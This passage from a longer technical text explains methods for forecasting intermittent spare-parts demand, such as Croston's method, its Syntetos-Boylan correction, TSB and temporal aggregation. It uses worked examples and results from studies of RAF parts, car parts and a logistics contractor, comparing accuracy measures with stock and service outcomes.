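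In month 5, the estimated size rises from 4 to 4 + 0.2 × (9 − 4) = 5. The last demand was 5 months earlier, so the estimated interval falls from 10 to 10 + 0.2 × (5 − 10) = 9. The forecast becomes 5/9, or 0.56 a month. In month 19, after an interval of 14 months, the size falls to 5 + 0.2 × (2 − 5) = 4.4 and the interval rises to 9 + 0.2 × (14 − 9) = 10, so the forecast becomes 0.44. With the same constant, the exponential smoothing forecast falls to 0.16 by month 4 and then jumps to 1.93 in month 5.

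Croston's forecasts are slightly too high on average because the method divides by an estimate of the interval between demands. Suppose the true interval is 10 months and the estimate is 8 half the time and 12 the other half. The estimate is right on average, but 1/8 and 1/12 average 0.104 instead of 0.1. A larger smoothing constant makes the estimated interval noisier, which increases the bias. If demands arrive at random and the intervals are long, the forecast is too high by a fraction of about α/(2 − α), where α is the smoothing constant for the intervals.

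The Syntetos-Boylan method multiplies Croston's forecast by 1 − α/2. This cancels the bias, since

(1 + α/(2 − α)) · (1 − α/2) = (2/(2 − α)) · ((2 − α)/2) = 1

For the hypothetical spare part, the correction factor is 0.9, which reduces 0.56 to 0.50 and 0.44 to 0.40. The correction exactly cancels the bias only when the intervals between demands are very long. With a true mean interval of 10 months and a smoothing constant of 0.2, Croston's method is 10% too high on average and the corrected version is 1% too low.

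Neither version updates its forecast in months without demand. If the RAF retired the aircraft that used the part, the forecast would stay where the last demand left it. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2011), in *Intermittent demand*, replaced the interval with the probability of a demand in a given month. Their method, TSB, moves this probability towards 1 after each month with a demand and towards 0 after each month without one. It estimates demand size as Croston's method does, then multiplies the size by the probability to get the forecast. This avoids the bias that Croston's method gets from dividing by the estimated interval.

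The probability needs a much smaller constant because the method updates it every month. Babai and colleagues show that dividing Croston's constant by the average interval gives about the same speed of adjustment, so the constant here is 0.2/10 = 0.02. The probability starts at 0.1, and each empty month multiplies it by 0.98, so after four months it is 0.092. The demand in month 5 raises it to 0.98 × 0.092 + 0.02 = 0.110. With a demand size of 5, the forecast is 0.55.

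| After month | Demand that month | Exponential smoothing | Croston | Syntetos-Boylan | TSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.93 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 19 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 79 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Five years after the last demand, Croston's method still predicts more than five units a year, while the TSB forecast has fallen by more than two thirds and continues to fall by 2% a month. TSB does have a mild form of the exponential smoothing problem, because its forecast also peaks just after a demand. By the formula above, the peak is about 18% too high with these constants. Babai and colleagues acknowledge that TSB is unbiased over all months but not over the months when orders go out.

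Dead parts are common. The 2011 paper cites a petrochemical company where 54% of the stocked parts had no demand for five years. Doszyń (2020), in *Accuracy of Intermittent Demand Forecasting Systems in the Enterprise*, found a similar problem in weekly sales of 13,783 products from a warehouse near Szczecin in Poland. Over the last five weeks of data, Croston's forecasts were too high by 64–86% of average past sales, depending on the smoothing constants. The Syntetos-Boylan forecasts were too high by 53–82%, since a correction of a few percent makes little difference for a product that has stopped selling. The TSB forecasts were within 5% of the right level. Among the few products that sold in most weeks, however, the Syntetos-Boylan method did best.

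### The zero forecast against the others

Teunter and Duncan's 2006 study tested most of these methods on 5,000 RAF parts that had at least one demand between 1997 and 2002. It used the same data set as the 84-month one, but only the last six of the seven years. Petropoulos and colleagues, who used 5,000 RAF parts over all seven years, cite Teunter and Duncan as earlier users of the data, and Teunter is also an author of the 2014 paper that gives the dates.

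The study compared monthly forecasts from five methods with a forecast of zero. The methods were a 12-month moving average, exponential smoothing, Croston's method, the Syntetos-Boylan method, and Levén and Segerstedt's version of Croston's method, which smooths the ratio of demand size to the interval between demands each time a demand occurs. All the smoothing constants were 0.15. The zero forecast had the lowest MAE, at 1.58. The moving average and exponential smoothing both scored about 2.9, and the three Croston-type methods scored between 3.4 and 4.2. The zero forecast also had the lowest RMSE, at 5.86, while the other five ranged from 6.00 to 6.78.

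This comparison did not include bootstrapping. Bootstrapping draws months at random from a part's own history and adds them up, so it forecasts total demand over the lead time instead of demand per month. Gilliland, in *The objectives of forecasting*, reports that in a 2008 talk by Teunter, the zero forecast had a lower error than all five methods and bootstrapping.

Teunter and Duncan concluded that errors per period are the wrong way to compare methods for such parts. They did not recommend forecasting zero, but used it as a benchmark to show this. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had done so before.

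They correctly attribute the MAE result to the many empty months. They also apply this explanation to squared error, but forecasting the true mean gives a lower expected squared error than forecasting zero, however many months are empty.

Estimation error better explains the RMSE result. By the rule in the previous section, an average has to cover more than variance/mean² months to have a lower RMSE than a forecast of zero, which is about 14 months for a typical RAF part. The moving average covered only 12 months, and a smoothing constant of 0.15 is equivalent to an average of about 12 months.

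A later test by Babai and colleagues supports this. They used the first 36 months to start the forecasts and the remaining 48 to score them, and tried many constants. The table shows the results for the constants with the lowest average squared error across all parts. A positive average error means the forecasts were too high.

| Method | Average error | MSE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.34 | 238.2 | 0.87 |
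| Last value repeated | 0.00 | 449.6 | 1.64 |
| Exponential smoothing | −0.12 | 233.8 | 1.51 |
| Croston | 0.41 | 232.9 | 1.49 |
| Syntetos-Boylan | 0.16 | 231.0 | 1.41 |
| TSB | −0.18 | 232.2 | 1.40 |

Exponential smoothing worked best with a constant of 0.05, which is equivalent to averaging over 39 months. With that constant, it has a lower squared error than the zero forecast. The other three smoothing methods also have a lower squared error than the zero forecast, but by 3% at most. The zero forecast still has by far the lowest MASE.

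The average error of Croston's method is 31% of average demand, about three times the bias that the formula predicts for the smoothing constant used. Babai and colleagues suspect that demand for many of the parts changed over the period, which would make formulas that assume a steady rate unreliable.

### Judging by service

Teunter and Duncan instead turned each forecast into a stock level and checked how well the stock met demand. They chose a target service level, such as 95% of replacement orders arriving in time. The order-up-to level then has to be high enough to cover demand during the lead time with that probability.

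The stock level was calculated from the mean and standard deviation of demand over a lead time of L months. For most methods, the mean was L times the monthly forecast and the standard deviation was √L times the RMSE of past forecasts. Bootstrapping estimated both directly from 10,000 random draws of L months each. If lead-time demand is assumed to be normally distributed, the stock level for a 95% service target is the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations. Stock levels were set using the first four years of data, and the service level achieved was measured over the last two, for targets of 90% and above.

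This test reversed the ranking. The zero forecast did worst, although it kept some stock because its past errors produced a safety margin. The moving average and exponential smoothing did better, with similar results. Bootstrapping beat both, and the three Croston-type methods did best.

All the methods fell well short of their targets, and this gives an advantage to any method that forecasts too high. This may be why Croston's original method did slightly better than the Syntetos-Boylan version, which differs only in that its forecasts are lower.

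Teunter and Duncan traced the shortfall to how they had calculated demand over the lead time. A demand triggers each order, so every lead time starts with a demand. Multiplying the monthly forecast by L does not account for this. They instead used the estimated demand size for the first month and the monthly forecast for the other L − 1. For the imaginary part above, with 4 units every 10 months and a lead time of nine months, expected demand rises from 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 units to 4 + 8 × 0.4 = 7.2.

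With this change, Croston's method, the Syntetos-Boylan method and bootstrapping all came much closer to their targets. They fell slightly short of targets under about 94% and slightly exceeded higher ones, which the paper attributes to the normal distribution. The change can't be applied to the moving average, exponential smoothing or the Levén-Segerstedt version, because these don't estimate demand size separately. Levén-Segerstedt had been the best method in the first test. The paper recommends Croston's method with the new calculation, since bootstrapping was as good but harder to set up. The version of the paper that Teunter and Duncan published in 2009 also compares the stock each method requires, and again ranks the Croston-type methods and bootstrapping first.

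### The ordering rule matters too

The two tests used the same forecasts and differed only in the formula for the order level, yet service differed considerably. A stock-based comparison therefore measures the combined performance of a forecast and an ordering rule, and a different rule can change which forecast performs best.

Teunter and Duncan had already complained that every earlier study they found used its own rule for comparing methods. Eaves and Kingsman, for example, started with no safety stock, found the largest backlog, and raised the order level by that amount so that no demand went unmet. They then compared average stock. This procedure ignores how well a method predicts the variability of demand, and no real store can guarantee 100% service. Sani and Kingsman compared methods on stock and on service separately, but a method with less stock usually gives worse service, so the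 two results don't give a ranking.

Plotting stock against backlog avoids that difficulty. Babai and colleagues set the order level at expected demand plus k standard deviations and repeated the calculation for many values of k. This gives each method a curve, and the best method has the least backlog for any given amount of stock.

On the RAF parts, Croston's method was clearly the best, even though it had the third-lowest MSE and the largest bias of the four smoothing methods. A buyer who chose by accuracy would have picked a different method. On the 3,000 car parts that Syntetos, Boylan and Croston used to check their categories, the curves of all the smoothing methods nearly overlapped.

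Babai and colleagues also looked separately at parts with falling demand, where the TSB method should have an advantage. TSB was the best method on 469 such car parts, but Croston's method was again the best on 190 such RAF parts. The RAF data are a weak test of how methods deal with dead parts, because the sample includes only parts with at least a few demands during the seven years and so leaves out parts that were already dead in 1996.

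The result for Croston's method also depends on how the simulation treats unmet demand. Babai and colleagues assume that customers wait. Kourentzes (2014), in *On Intermittent Demand Model Optimisation and Selection*, and Petropoulos and colleagues assume that customers go to a competitor, which is more realistic for a garage than for an air force. Petropoulos and colleagues ran simulations with demand patterns from the RAF parts, and their new method performed about as well as Croston's and the Syntetos-Boylan method.

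### Periods in stock

Wallström and Segerstedt (2010), in *Evaluation of forecasting error measurements and techniques for intermittent demand*, proposed a measure that takes account of stock without needing an ordering rule. Periods in stock treats the forecast as a delivery to an imaginary store. In every period the forecast quantity arrives and the actual demand leaves, and the measure adds up the balances at the end of each period:

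periods in stock = sum over all periods of (total forecast so far − total demand so far)

A positive result means that units sat in the store, and a negative one means that customers were waiting.

Deep and Shallow's *Forecast Error Measures* (2020) explains the periods-in-stock measure with a three-day example from Wallström's thesis. The forecast is one unit a day and there is no demand, so the stock balances are 1, 2 and 3, which total 6. The first day's unit has spent three days in the store, the second day's two and the third day's one, which also adds up to 6.

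Now suppose that customers want three units on one of the three days. The forecast of one a day then has the right total, so its errors add up to zero whichever day it is. Its MAE is always 1.33, compared with 1.00 for the zero forecast. Periods in stock differs from day to day:

| Demand | Forecast of one a day | Zero forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Three units on day 1 | −2 − 1 + 0 = −3 | −3 − 3 − 3 = −9 |
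| Three units on day 2 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 3 − 3 = −6 |
| Three units on day 3 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 0 − 3 = −3 |
| No demand | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 0 |

The zero forecast scores badly when the demand comes early, because the shortage lasts until the end of the test. When the demand comes on the last day, the two forecasts' scores are equally far from zero, and with no demand at all the zero forecast scores perfectly. Kourentzes acknowledges that periods in stock can still favour a zero forecast on very sparse series, though less often than the usual measures do. If a part has a demand every ten months, a short test will often end before the shortage builds up.

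When an analyst averages results across parts, a surplus of one part can also offset a shortage of another. Kourentzes therefore takes the absolute value of each result, which hides whether the forecasts were too high or too low, and divides it by the part's average demand to make parts comparable.

Related measures use the same imaginary store. The number of shortages is the share of periods in which cumulative demand exceeds the cumulative forecast. Stock-keeping-oriented prediction error costs, or SPEC, puts separate weights on units in the store and units that customers are waiting for, commonly 0.25 and 0.75 in retail.

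Deep and Shallow applied many of these measures to 3,671 daily sales series from a British online gift shop, 98% of them intermittent or lumpy. The methods were exponential smoothing, ARIMA (a standard family of time-series models), Croston's method and the zero forecast. The zero forecast ranked best on MAE, MASE and the symmetric MAPE, and worst on the total error and on periods in stock. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA both ranked above Croston's method on periods in stock.

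SPEC's results also depend on its weights. With a weight of only 0.25 on missed sales, they moved closer to those of MASE and similar measures. Deep and Shallow attributes this to the heavy penalty on storage, which favours low forecasts. A stock-based measure can therefore favour low forecasts, as the MAE does, if its costs are wrong.

The imaginary store is also much simpler than a real one. It has no lead time or safety stock, and it counts a missing screw the same as a missing £4,962 part. A full simulation can include these factors, but Doszyń notes that firms often lack the necessary information about service and stock levels. Doszyń's score for the Szczecin warehouse adds the size of the average signed error to the MAE, after dividing both by average past sales. The TSB method scored best, at 1.44 with its best constants, compared with 1.82 for the zero forecast and at least 2.79 for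 Croston's method.

### Choosing the smoothing constants

Most studies use the same smoothing constants for every part, usually between 0.05 and 0.3. For products that sell often, the usual advice is to fit the constants to each series by choosing the values that would have minimized past errors.

When Babai and colleagues fitted constants to each RAF part individually, the MSE rose from 231–234 with shared constants to 262–267, depending on the method. Every fitted method was worse than the zero forecast, which had an MSE of 238. Part of the difference may arise because they apparently chose the shared constants by the error in the same months they used for scoring. But individual fitting also fails because a typical part has four demands in 36 months, and Croston's method changes its forecast only at a demand, so the fit has about four updates to learn from.

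Petropoulos and colleagues found that fitting the smoothing constant helped on the same parts. They tested only the last 12 months, which left at least 72 months for fitting, and they compared the results with a fixed constant of 0.1 instead of the best shared one. For Croston's method, fitting reduced the squared error by only 0.1% and the absolute error by 4%. The forecasts went from 12% too high on average to 2% too high. On such sparse data, lower forecasts automatically reduce the absolute error, so most of the 4% probably comes from the smaller bias.

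Repeating the last value had the lowest absolute error of all the methods in that comparison but the highest squared error. The study didn't test a forecast of zero. It divided absolute error by average demand, so always forecasting zero would have scored about 1 if demand in the last year matched the average. Repeating the last value scored 1.66, and the fitted Croston's method scored 1.88.

Fitting the constants also requires choosing an error measure. Minimising the MAE pulls them towards the values that give the lowest forecasts. Kourentzes compared five measures on the 3,000 car parts: the MSE, the MAE, the absolute value of periods in stock, and two new ones, the mean squared rate and the mean absolute rate. The new measures compare each forecast with average monthly demand up to that point, instead of that month's demand, because Croston's method forecasts a rate.

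The study fitted Croston's method, the Syntetos-Boylan method, the TSB method and exponential smoothing with each measure, then forecast one, three and five months ahead. It ranked the five measures by the periods in stock that the resulting forecasts produced. An average rank of 1 means a measure was always best, and 5 means it was always worst.

| Measure minimised in fitting | Average rank |
|---|---|
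| Mean absolute rate | 2.86 |
| Mean squared rate | 2.87 |
| MSE | 3.01 |
| MAE | 3.04 |
| Periods in stock | 3.22 |

The two rate measures were significantly better than the others overall, though the differences were small. In the stock simulations, they gave higher service with less stock than the MSE or MAE. They also led to low smoothing constants, close to the values researchers usually recommend, while the other measures often led to high ones that made the forecasts volatile.

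Periods in stock ranked last even though the ranking used that same measure. A badly fitting forecast can easily produce a total close to zero over a whole series, because early shortages cancel later surpluses.

The car parts are much easier to forecast than the RAF parts because demand for them is far more frequent. The rate measures also have a weakness, because the average up to a given month weights the oldest and newest demand equally. If a part is going out of use, this favours smoothing constants that make forecasts adjust too slowly.

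Kourentzes also fitted the starting values for size and interval, which improved the results. With low smoothing constants, a bad starting value affects the forecasts until the end of a 24-month series. With both changes, the fitted versions of Croston's method and the TSB method beat every fixed constant from 0.05 to 0.20. The fitted Syntetos-Boylan method was about as good as the best fixed constants.

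Kourentzes then used each of the five measures to choose a method for each part, picking the method that had fitted the past data best. No measure led to significantly better choices than the others, and none gave substantially better results than using one method for all the parts.

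## Royal Air Force spare parts: adding up months before forecasting

Croston's method and its successors handle the zeros in the monthly records of the RAF parts. Another approach removes most of the zeros before forecasting by adding up demand over blocks of several months, called buckets. Nikolopoulos and colleagues proposed it in 2011 as the aggregate-disaggregate intermittent demand approach (ADIDA).

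### One part, step by step

Suppose a part has 26 months of records, with demands for 3 units in month 1, 2 in month 7, 6 in month 15, 1 in month 17 and 4 in month 24. The forecaster picks a bucket length, say eight months, and adds up the demand in each bucket, counting back from the latest month. Months 19 to 26 total 4 units, months 11 to 18 total 7, and months 3 to 10 total 2. Months 1 and 2 don't fill a bucket, so the forecaster drops them, including the 3 units from month 1.

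Any method can then forecast the bucket that follows 2, 7 and 4. Exponential smoothing with a constant of 0.2 starts at the first bucket's value of 2, rises to 3 and ends at 3.2, which is the forecast. Croston's method gives the same forecast because it is equivalent to exponential smoothing when no period is empty.

The last step divides the 3.2 units equally among the eight months, which gives 0.4 a month. This assumes that demand has no pattern within the bucket, such as a season. A forecaster who sees a pattern can split the total by past percentages instead, as Luna and Ballini did to turn weekly forecasts of cash withdrawals into daily ones. A stock planner who only needs the total can skip this step.

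Aggregation makes the most difference to the crudest method, which repeats the last value. On the monthly record, this method forecasts zero because month 26 had no demand. Two months earlier, it would have forecast 4 units a month. With eight-month buckets, it forecasts 4 units per bucket, or 0.5 a month, which is the average of the last eight months.

### Which bucket length

The 2011 study by Nikolopoulos and colleagues used the same 5,000 RAF parts. According to *Demand Forecasting by Temporal Aggregation* (Rostami-Tabar, Babai and colleagues, 2013), they grouped demand into buckets of 2 to 24 months, forecast it with three methods (repeating the last value, Croston's and the Syntetos-Boylan method), and split the forecasts back into months to measure the errors. Aggregation often improved accuracy considerably. The best bucket length overall was eight or nine months, depending on the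 method, though it varied from part to part. According to *Forecast Combinations for Intermittent Demand* (Petropoulos and Kourentzes, 2015), the study did not prove that this length was optimal.

Totals over longer buckets are zero less often and vary less relative to their mean, but there are fewer buckets. The table shows this for a part with a 10% chance of demand each month, demand sizes that vary as much as the typical RAF part's, and six years of records. The last column is the standard deviation of the bucket total divided by its mean.

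| Bucket length | Buckets in six years | Empty buckets | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 72 | 90% | 3.7 |
| 3 months | 24 | 73% | 2.1 |
| 8 months | 9 | 43% | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 6 | 28% | 1.1 |
| 24 months | 3 | 8% | 0.8 |

As with the overdose records, the steadier totals contain no new information about the rate, so any gain must come from how a forecasting method uses the records. Adding up months also hides when demand occurred within each bucket. A part whose demand stopped four months ago can look the same as one that sold last week.

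Nikolopoulos and colleagues also suggested a rule that avoids searching for the best bucket length by setting it to the lead time plus the review period, which is the time between two stock checks. An order placed today has to last until the next one can arrive, so the planner needs to know total demand over that period. The rule gave very promising results on the RAF parts. The planner can also measure the variability of that total directly from past buckets, whereas the usual shortcut of multiplying the monthly error by the square root of the lead time assumes that errors in different months are independent.

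The RAF data are a poor test of why the rule works. The average lead time, the typical gap between demands and the best bucket length were all about nine months, so matching buckets to the lead time or to the gap between demands would have given almost the same length. The rule also breaks down for the slowest deliveries, because with a lead time of 24 months and monthly reviews, six years of records contain only two full buckets.

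The stock results are more encouraging than the accuracy results. *Impact of Temporal Aggregation on Stock Control Performance of Intermittent Demand Estimators* (Babai, Ali and Nikolopoulos, 2012) reports a simulation of an order-up-to policy for the RAF parts, with service targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. Forecasting in buckets gave higher service than forecasting in months. Buckets were also more efficient when service and cost were compared together, especially at high targets. Exponential smoothing did better on buckets at every target, but Croston's method did better on the monthly records at low targets.

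Exponential smoothing probably gains more because buckets lower the peak in its forecast after each demand. For a part that averages one demand every ten months, with a smoothing constant of 0.15, the forecast from monthly data peaks at 2.35 times the true rate. With eight-month buckets, the latest ending in the month of the demand, the peak is 1.17 times the true rate.

In the MIT master's thesis *Intermittent demand forecasting for inventory control*, Chau (2020) found something similar using a company's data and simulations. When high service mattered, time buckets that took the lead time into account gave a better combination of holding cost and service.

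### What the theory can and can't settle

Rostami-Tabar and colleagues derived the squared error of exponential smoothing with and without aggregation. Their formulas are simplest when demand in different months is independent. If α is the smoothing constant for months, β the constant for buckets and k the bucket length, the expected squared errors of a monthly forecast are

smoothing months: variance × (1 + α/(2 − α))

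smoothing buckets: variance × (1 + β/(k(2 − β)))

The squared error of a forecast is the variance of monthly demand plus the squared error in estimating the demand rate. If the monthly and aggregated forecasts use the same smoothing constant, adding up demand over k months divides the estimation error by k. With a constant of 0.1 and eight-month buckets, the estimation error falls from 5.3% of the variance to 0.7%, and the total squared error falls by 4.4%. Even infinitely long buckets could reduce the total by only 5%.

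Smoothing the monthly data with a constant of 0.013 instead of 0.1 would achieve the same 4.4%. So for independent demand, aggregation is another way of giving old records more weight. It still has a practical advantage, because few forecasters would choose a constant as low as 0.013.

The full formulas allow neighbouring months to be related in one of two ways. In an autoregressive series, a fixed fraction of each month's deviation from the average carries over into the next month. In a moving-average series, a shock affects only its own month and the one after. If high months tend to follow high months, the latest month is useful for forecasting, and a bucket reduces its influence by combining it with older months. If 90% of each deviation carries over and both constants are 0.1, smoothing eight-month buckets gives a squared error 63% higher than smoothing months. If the relationship is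 weak or negative, buckets usually do better, provided β is not much larger than α.

For moving-average demand, the longest bucket under consideration is always the best. For autoregressive demand, no formula gives the best length directly, so the forecaster has to calculate the error for each length and choose the one with the lowest error. *A note on the forecast performance of temporal aggregation*, a later paper by the same group, extends the analysis to a mixture of the two patterns.

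These results assume that demand has no trend or season, that its random part follows a normal distribution, and that its average is far enough above zero to make negative demand very unlikely. These assumptions rule out series like those of the RAF parts, and Rostami-Tabar and colleagues say the results cover only fast-moving items. The results also assume that the forecaster uses exponential smoothing, which the group points out in *The impact of temporal aggregation on supply chains with ARMA(1,1) demand processes* isn't the best method for most of these demand patterns. A forecaster with the right monthly model could not gain from buckets, because they are only sums of months that the model already uses.

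In practice, the forecaster must also estimate which pattern a series follows. Kourentzes, Rostami-Tabar and Barrow (2017), in *Demand forecasting by temporal aggregation*, tested how much this matters on simulated series and on two sets of real weekly series, 229 products of a British manufacturer and 133 types of call to a call centre. None of the series were sparse. The researchers forecast up to 13 periods ahead with exponential smoothing, using the original series, 13-period buckets, the best bucket length according to the formulas, or a combination of many bucket lengths. The table shows the MAE relative to that of the original series, so values below 1 are improvements.

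| Series | 13-period bucket | Estimated best bucket | Many lengths combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, stable level | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| Simulated, wandering level | 1.353 | 1.170 | 1.044 |
| Manufacturer | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Call centre | 1.121 | 1.080 | 0.980 |

On series with a stable level, calculating the best bucket length was no better than setting it to the forecast horizon. This was true even for simulated autoregressive series that fit the theory exactly, because 60 past values are too few to identify the pattern reliably. When the level wandered, old records went out of date and single buckets did badly. Combining lengths was the safest choice, but on the real series it made the average signed error (bias) 9% larger than without aggregation. Single buckets made it 25–31% larger.

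Adding up forecasts can also be more accurate than adding up the data before forecasting. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues cite a study of 366 monthly tourism series as evidence for aggregation, but in that study, yearly totals of monthly or quarterly forecasts were more accurate than forecasts made from yearly data. This supports forecasting from monthly or quarterly data, at least for series with high counts and strong seasonality.

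### Combining several lengths

For most series, nobody can find out which bucket length is best, which is the argument for using several. Petropoulos and Kourentzes did this for the RAF parts. They forecast each part with every bucket length from 1 to 12 months, divided each forecast equally among its months, and averaged the 12 results. They fitted the methods on the first 72 months and tested them on the last 12.

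For comparison, they used a single bucket length of eight months, which the 2011 study had already found to be best on the same data. This gave the single length an advantage a real forecaster would not have. They also left out 1,190 parts with demand in fewer than four buckets at some length, so the results provide little evidence about the very sparsest parts.

The table gives two of their measures. The first is the squared error divided by the square of the part's average demand, and the second is the size of the periods in stock. Lower is better for both.

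| Method | Squared error: months | 8-month buckets | 1–12 combined | Periods in stock: months | 8-month buckets | 1–12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 77.53 | 67.27 | 67.55 | 113.2 | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| Moving average of 6 | 67.97 | 65.86 | 65.94 | 98.1 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Exponential smoothing | 66.14 | 66.03 | 65.93 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| Croston | 65.82 | 65.81 | 65.80 | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.5 |
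| Syntetos-Boylan | 65.80 | 65.79 | 65.79 | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

The gains were large only for the two methods that use short histories. A moving average of six eight-month buckets covers 48 months instead of six, which brings its squared error within 0.1% of the Syntetos-Boylan method's. The methods that already used long histories improved by at most 0.3% on squared error and 1.6% on periods in stock, and exponential smoothing got worse on the second measure. We would expect this from the formula for independent demand.

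The strongest argument for combining bucket lengths is that it did about as well as the eight-month bucket chosen with hindsight. Petropoulos and Kourentzes also tried choosing a suitable method for each length, using exponential smoothing for buckets that had no zeros left. This did slightly better than a simple combination, scoring 77.3 on periods in stock. Results were similar with three-month forecasts and with only 36 months of history.

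Averaging different methods on the monthly data, by contrast, didn't help. Averaging improves accuracy when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so that their errors partly cancel. On intermittent data, all the methods forecast a small positive rate, so they are all too high in a month without demand and nearly always all too low in a month with demand.

Smoothing the original monthly data beat aggregation for 70–88% of a different set of parts, the industrial materials in *Accuracy Is Not Service*. Petropoulos and colleagues later aggregated over volumes of demand instead of periods of time. They expected this to help most with lumpy parts because it evens out demand sizes.

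### Trend and season in longer buckets

Most methods for intermittent demand give the same forecast for every future month, with no trend or season. A product can still sell more in winter, or less each year, but the zeros in its monthly record can hide these patterns. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos (2021) looked for them in the RAF parts in *Elucidate structure in intermittent demand series*. Although most months had no demand, 11.8% of the parts had some demand in every year.

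They used buckets of one, two, three, four, six and twelve months, all of which fit evenly into a year. For buckets with many zeros they used the TSB method. For the others they used exponential smoothing models with optional trend and season, and chose among them with a statistical criterion. They then adjusted all the forecasts so that the monthly forecasts add up to the quarterly ones, and the quarterly ones to the yearly one. This arrangement is called a temporal hierarchy.

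If every forecast is flat, this version of the adjustment gives the same result as averaging the forecast rates from the six bucket lengths equally. For example, with quarterly data at three levels, forecasts of 2 a quarter, 5 a half-year and 12 a year are quarterly rates of 2, 2.5 and 3, so the adjusted forecast is 2.5 for every quarter. A temporal hierarchy differs from an equal average only if the forecasts at some bucket length have a trend or seasonal pattern, part of which then carries over to the monthly forecasts.

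The researchers found a trend or seasonality in about 20% of parts when they switched to TSB above 10% zeros, and in 50–56% when they switched above 40%. Some of these patterns may not be real. The first forecasts had only 60 months of history, so any trend in yearly totals was estimated from five numbers.

Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos compared the hierarchy's forecasts of total demand over the next 3, 6 and 12 months with those of the TSB method alone. Using totals avoids the trouble with monthly errors. The hierarchy's RMSE was 0.4–1.5% lower, and the size of its average signed error was 0.6–3.3% smaller. The gains in RMSE were statistically significant except with the 40% limit. The hierarchy's forecast ranges were also 1–3% better on average, and better for about two thirds of the parts, on a score that rewards narrow ranges and penalises outcomes outside them. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos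 argue that small gains matter if the parts are expensive, and that the consistency of the gains is a reason to adopt the method.

### Parts going out of use

A falling trend in demand matters most to a depot, because a part that goes out of use leaves behind stock that is no longer needed. Sanguri, Patra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Intermittent demand, inventory obsolescence, and temporal aggregation forecasts* that averaging all bucket lengths equally is a mistake for such parts, since only the longer buckets show the decline. They propose fitting the weights to each part's past demand. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and in the stricter of two versions a longer bucket must get at least as much weight as a shorter one.

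They tested this on simulated series of 120 months and on 24 months of sales for 147 car parts. They used the TSB method to forecast sparse buckets and exponential smoothing for the rest. The table shows the squared error one month ahead, divided by the square of average past demand.

| Approach | Simulated, falling | Simulated, steady | Car parts, falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months only | 0.742 | 3.351 | 0.463 |
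| Single best bucket | 0.101 | 3.308 | 0.351 |
| Equal weights | 0.245 | 3.298 | 0.344 |
| Fitted weights, stricter version | 0.078 | 3.589 | 0.294 |

All forms of aggregation did much better than monthly forecasting when demand was falling. In the simulations, a single bucket had less than half the error of equal weights, and fitted weights were better still. On the car parts, a single bucket and equal weights did about equally well. When demand was steady, the existing approaches performed similarly, and fitted weights were 7% worse than using monthly data alone.

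The researchers' selection of series makes the gains look larger than a depot could expect. They kept only simulated series whose yearly totals fell every year, and only car parts whose demand fell in each of four successive half-years. Because the last year or half-year was also the test period, every series kept declining during the test, and a method that extends a decline was bound to do well. A depot can't tell in advance which declines will continue. The 147 car parts selected are also only 5% of the 3,000 in the original data.

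Sanguri and colleagues also simulated stock control, with a lead time of one month and monthly reviews. All the approaches forecast too high and so achieved high service levels, but the fitted weights did so with considerably less stock. These results have the same selection problem, because any method that forecasts less will save stock on parts whose demand is certain to fall. If demand for a part might recover, the same low forecast risks a shortage, and the RAF waited nine months on average for a new delivery.

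## A spare-parts contract: forecast accuracy against orders filled

The Royal Air Force studies judged forecasts by simulated stock, whereas the industrial materials mentioned in earlier sections come from a firm whose income depends on real stock. *Accuracy Is Not Service*, a September 2026 study by Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, describes this firm, a logistics contractor that supplies spare parts and is paid for an order only if every line on it, meaning every part requested, is available in full. The firm nevertheless chose its forecasting methods by their errors on single parts.

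Filling complete orders is much harder than keeping individual parts in stock. If each part is in stock 90% of the time, independently of the others, an order for five different parts is complete only 59% of the time.

The panel covers 4,558 parts over 81 months, and 70% of the monthly values are zero. The median part averages 0.47 units a month over the whole period and about two units in the months with any demand.

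### One ordering rule for 38 methods

The researchers compared 38 methods, including moving averages, exponential smoothing, the Croston family, machine learning and pretrained forecasting models, which are neural networks trained on many series and applied to new ones without retraining. Every method fed its forecasts into the same ordering rule. For each part, the rule sets a target stock level S, which is the demand expected before the next delivery can arrive plus a safety stock:

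S = (L + R) · μ + z · σ · √(L + R)

L is the lead time in months, R is the number of months between stock checks, μ is the monthly forecast and σ is the estimated standard deviation of monthly demand. The safety factor z comes from the normal distribution and is 0.84 for a service target of 80% and 1.28 for 90%. If the formula gives a negative number, the target stock is zero.

The researchers then replayed 20,330 real orders against the stock each method would have produced. If any line of an order was short, the whole order failed and its other parts stayed on the shelf for later orders.

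### The reversal

Methods with lower forecast errors tended to fill fewer orders. At a service target of 80%, the correlation between a method's rank on accuracy and its rank on complete orders filled was −0.555, where −1 means opposite rankings and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was negative at every target from 70% to 95%. Some of the 38 methods are nearly the same, such as three moving averages, but keeping only one method from each of eight classes strengthened the correlation to −0.88.

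A weighted moving average, which gives recent months more weight, had the lowest error on the parts in the order book. Croston's method and the aggregate-disaggregate approach (ADIDA) had errors among the highest. The table compares some of the methods on orders filled, and gives stock relative to the stock held when the forecast repeats the last value.

| Method | Complete orders | Stock |
|---|---|---|
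| TimesFM (pretrained) | 54% | 0.37 |
| Weighted moving average | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small (pretrained) | 57% | 0.54 |
| Last value repeated | 63% | 1.00 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 72% | 1.38 |
| LightGBM (machine learning) | 77% | 1.16 |
| TSB | 79% | 1.22 |
| Syntetos-Boylan | 85% | 1.36 |
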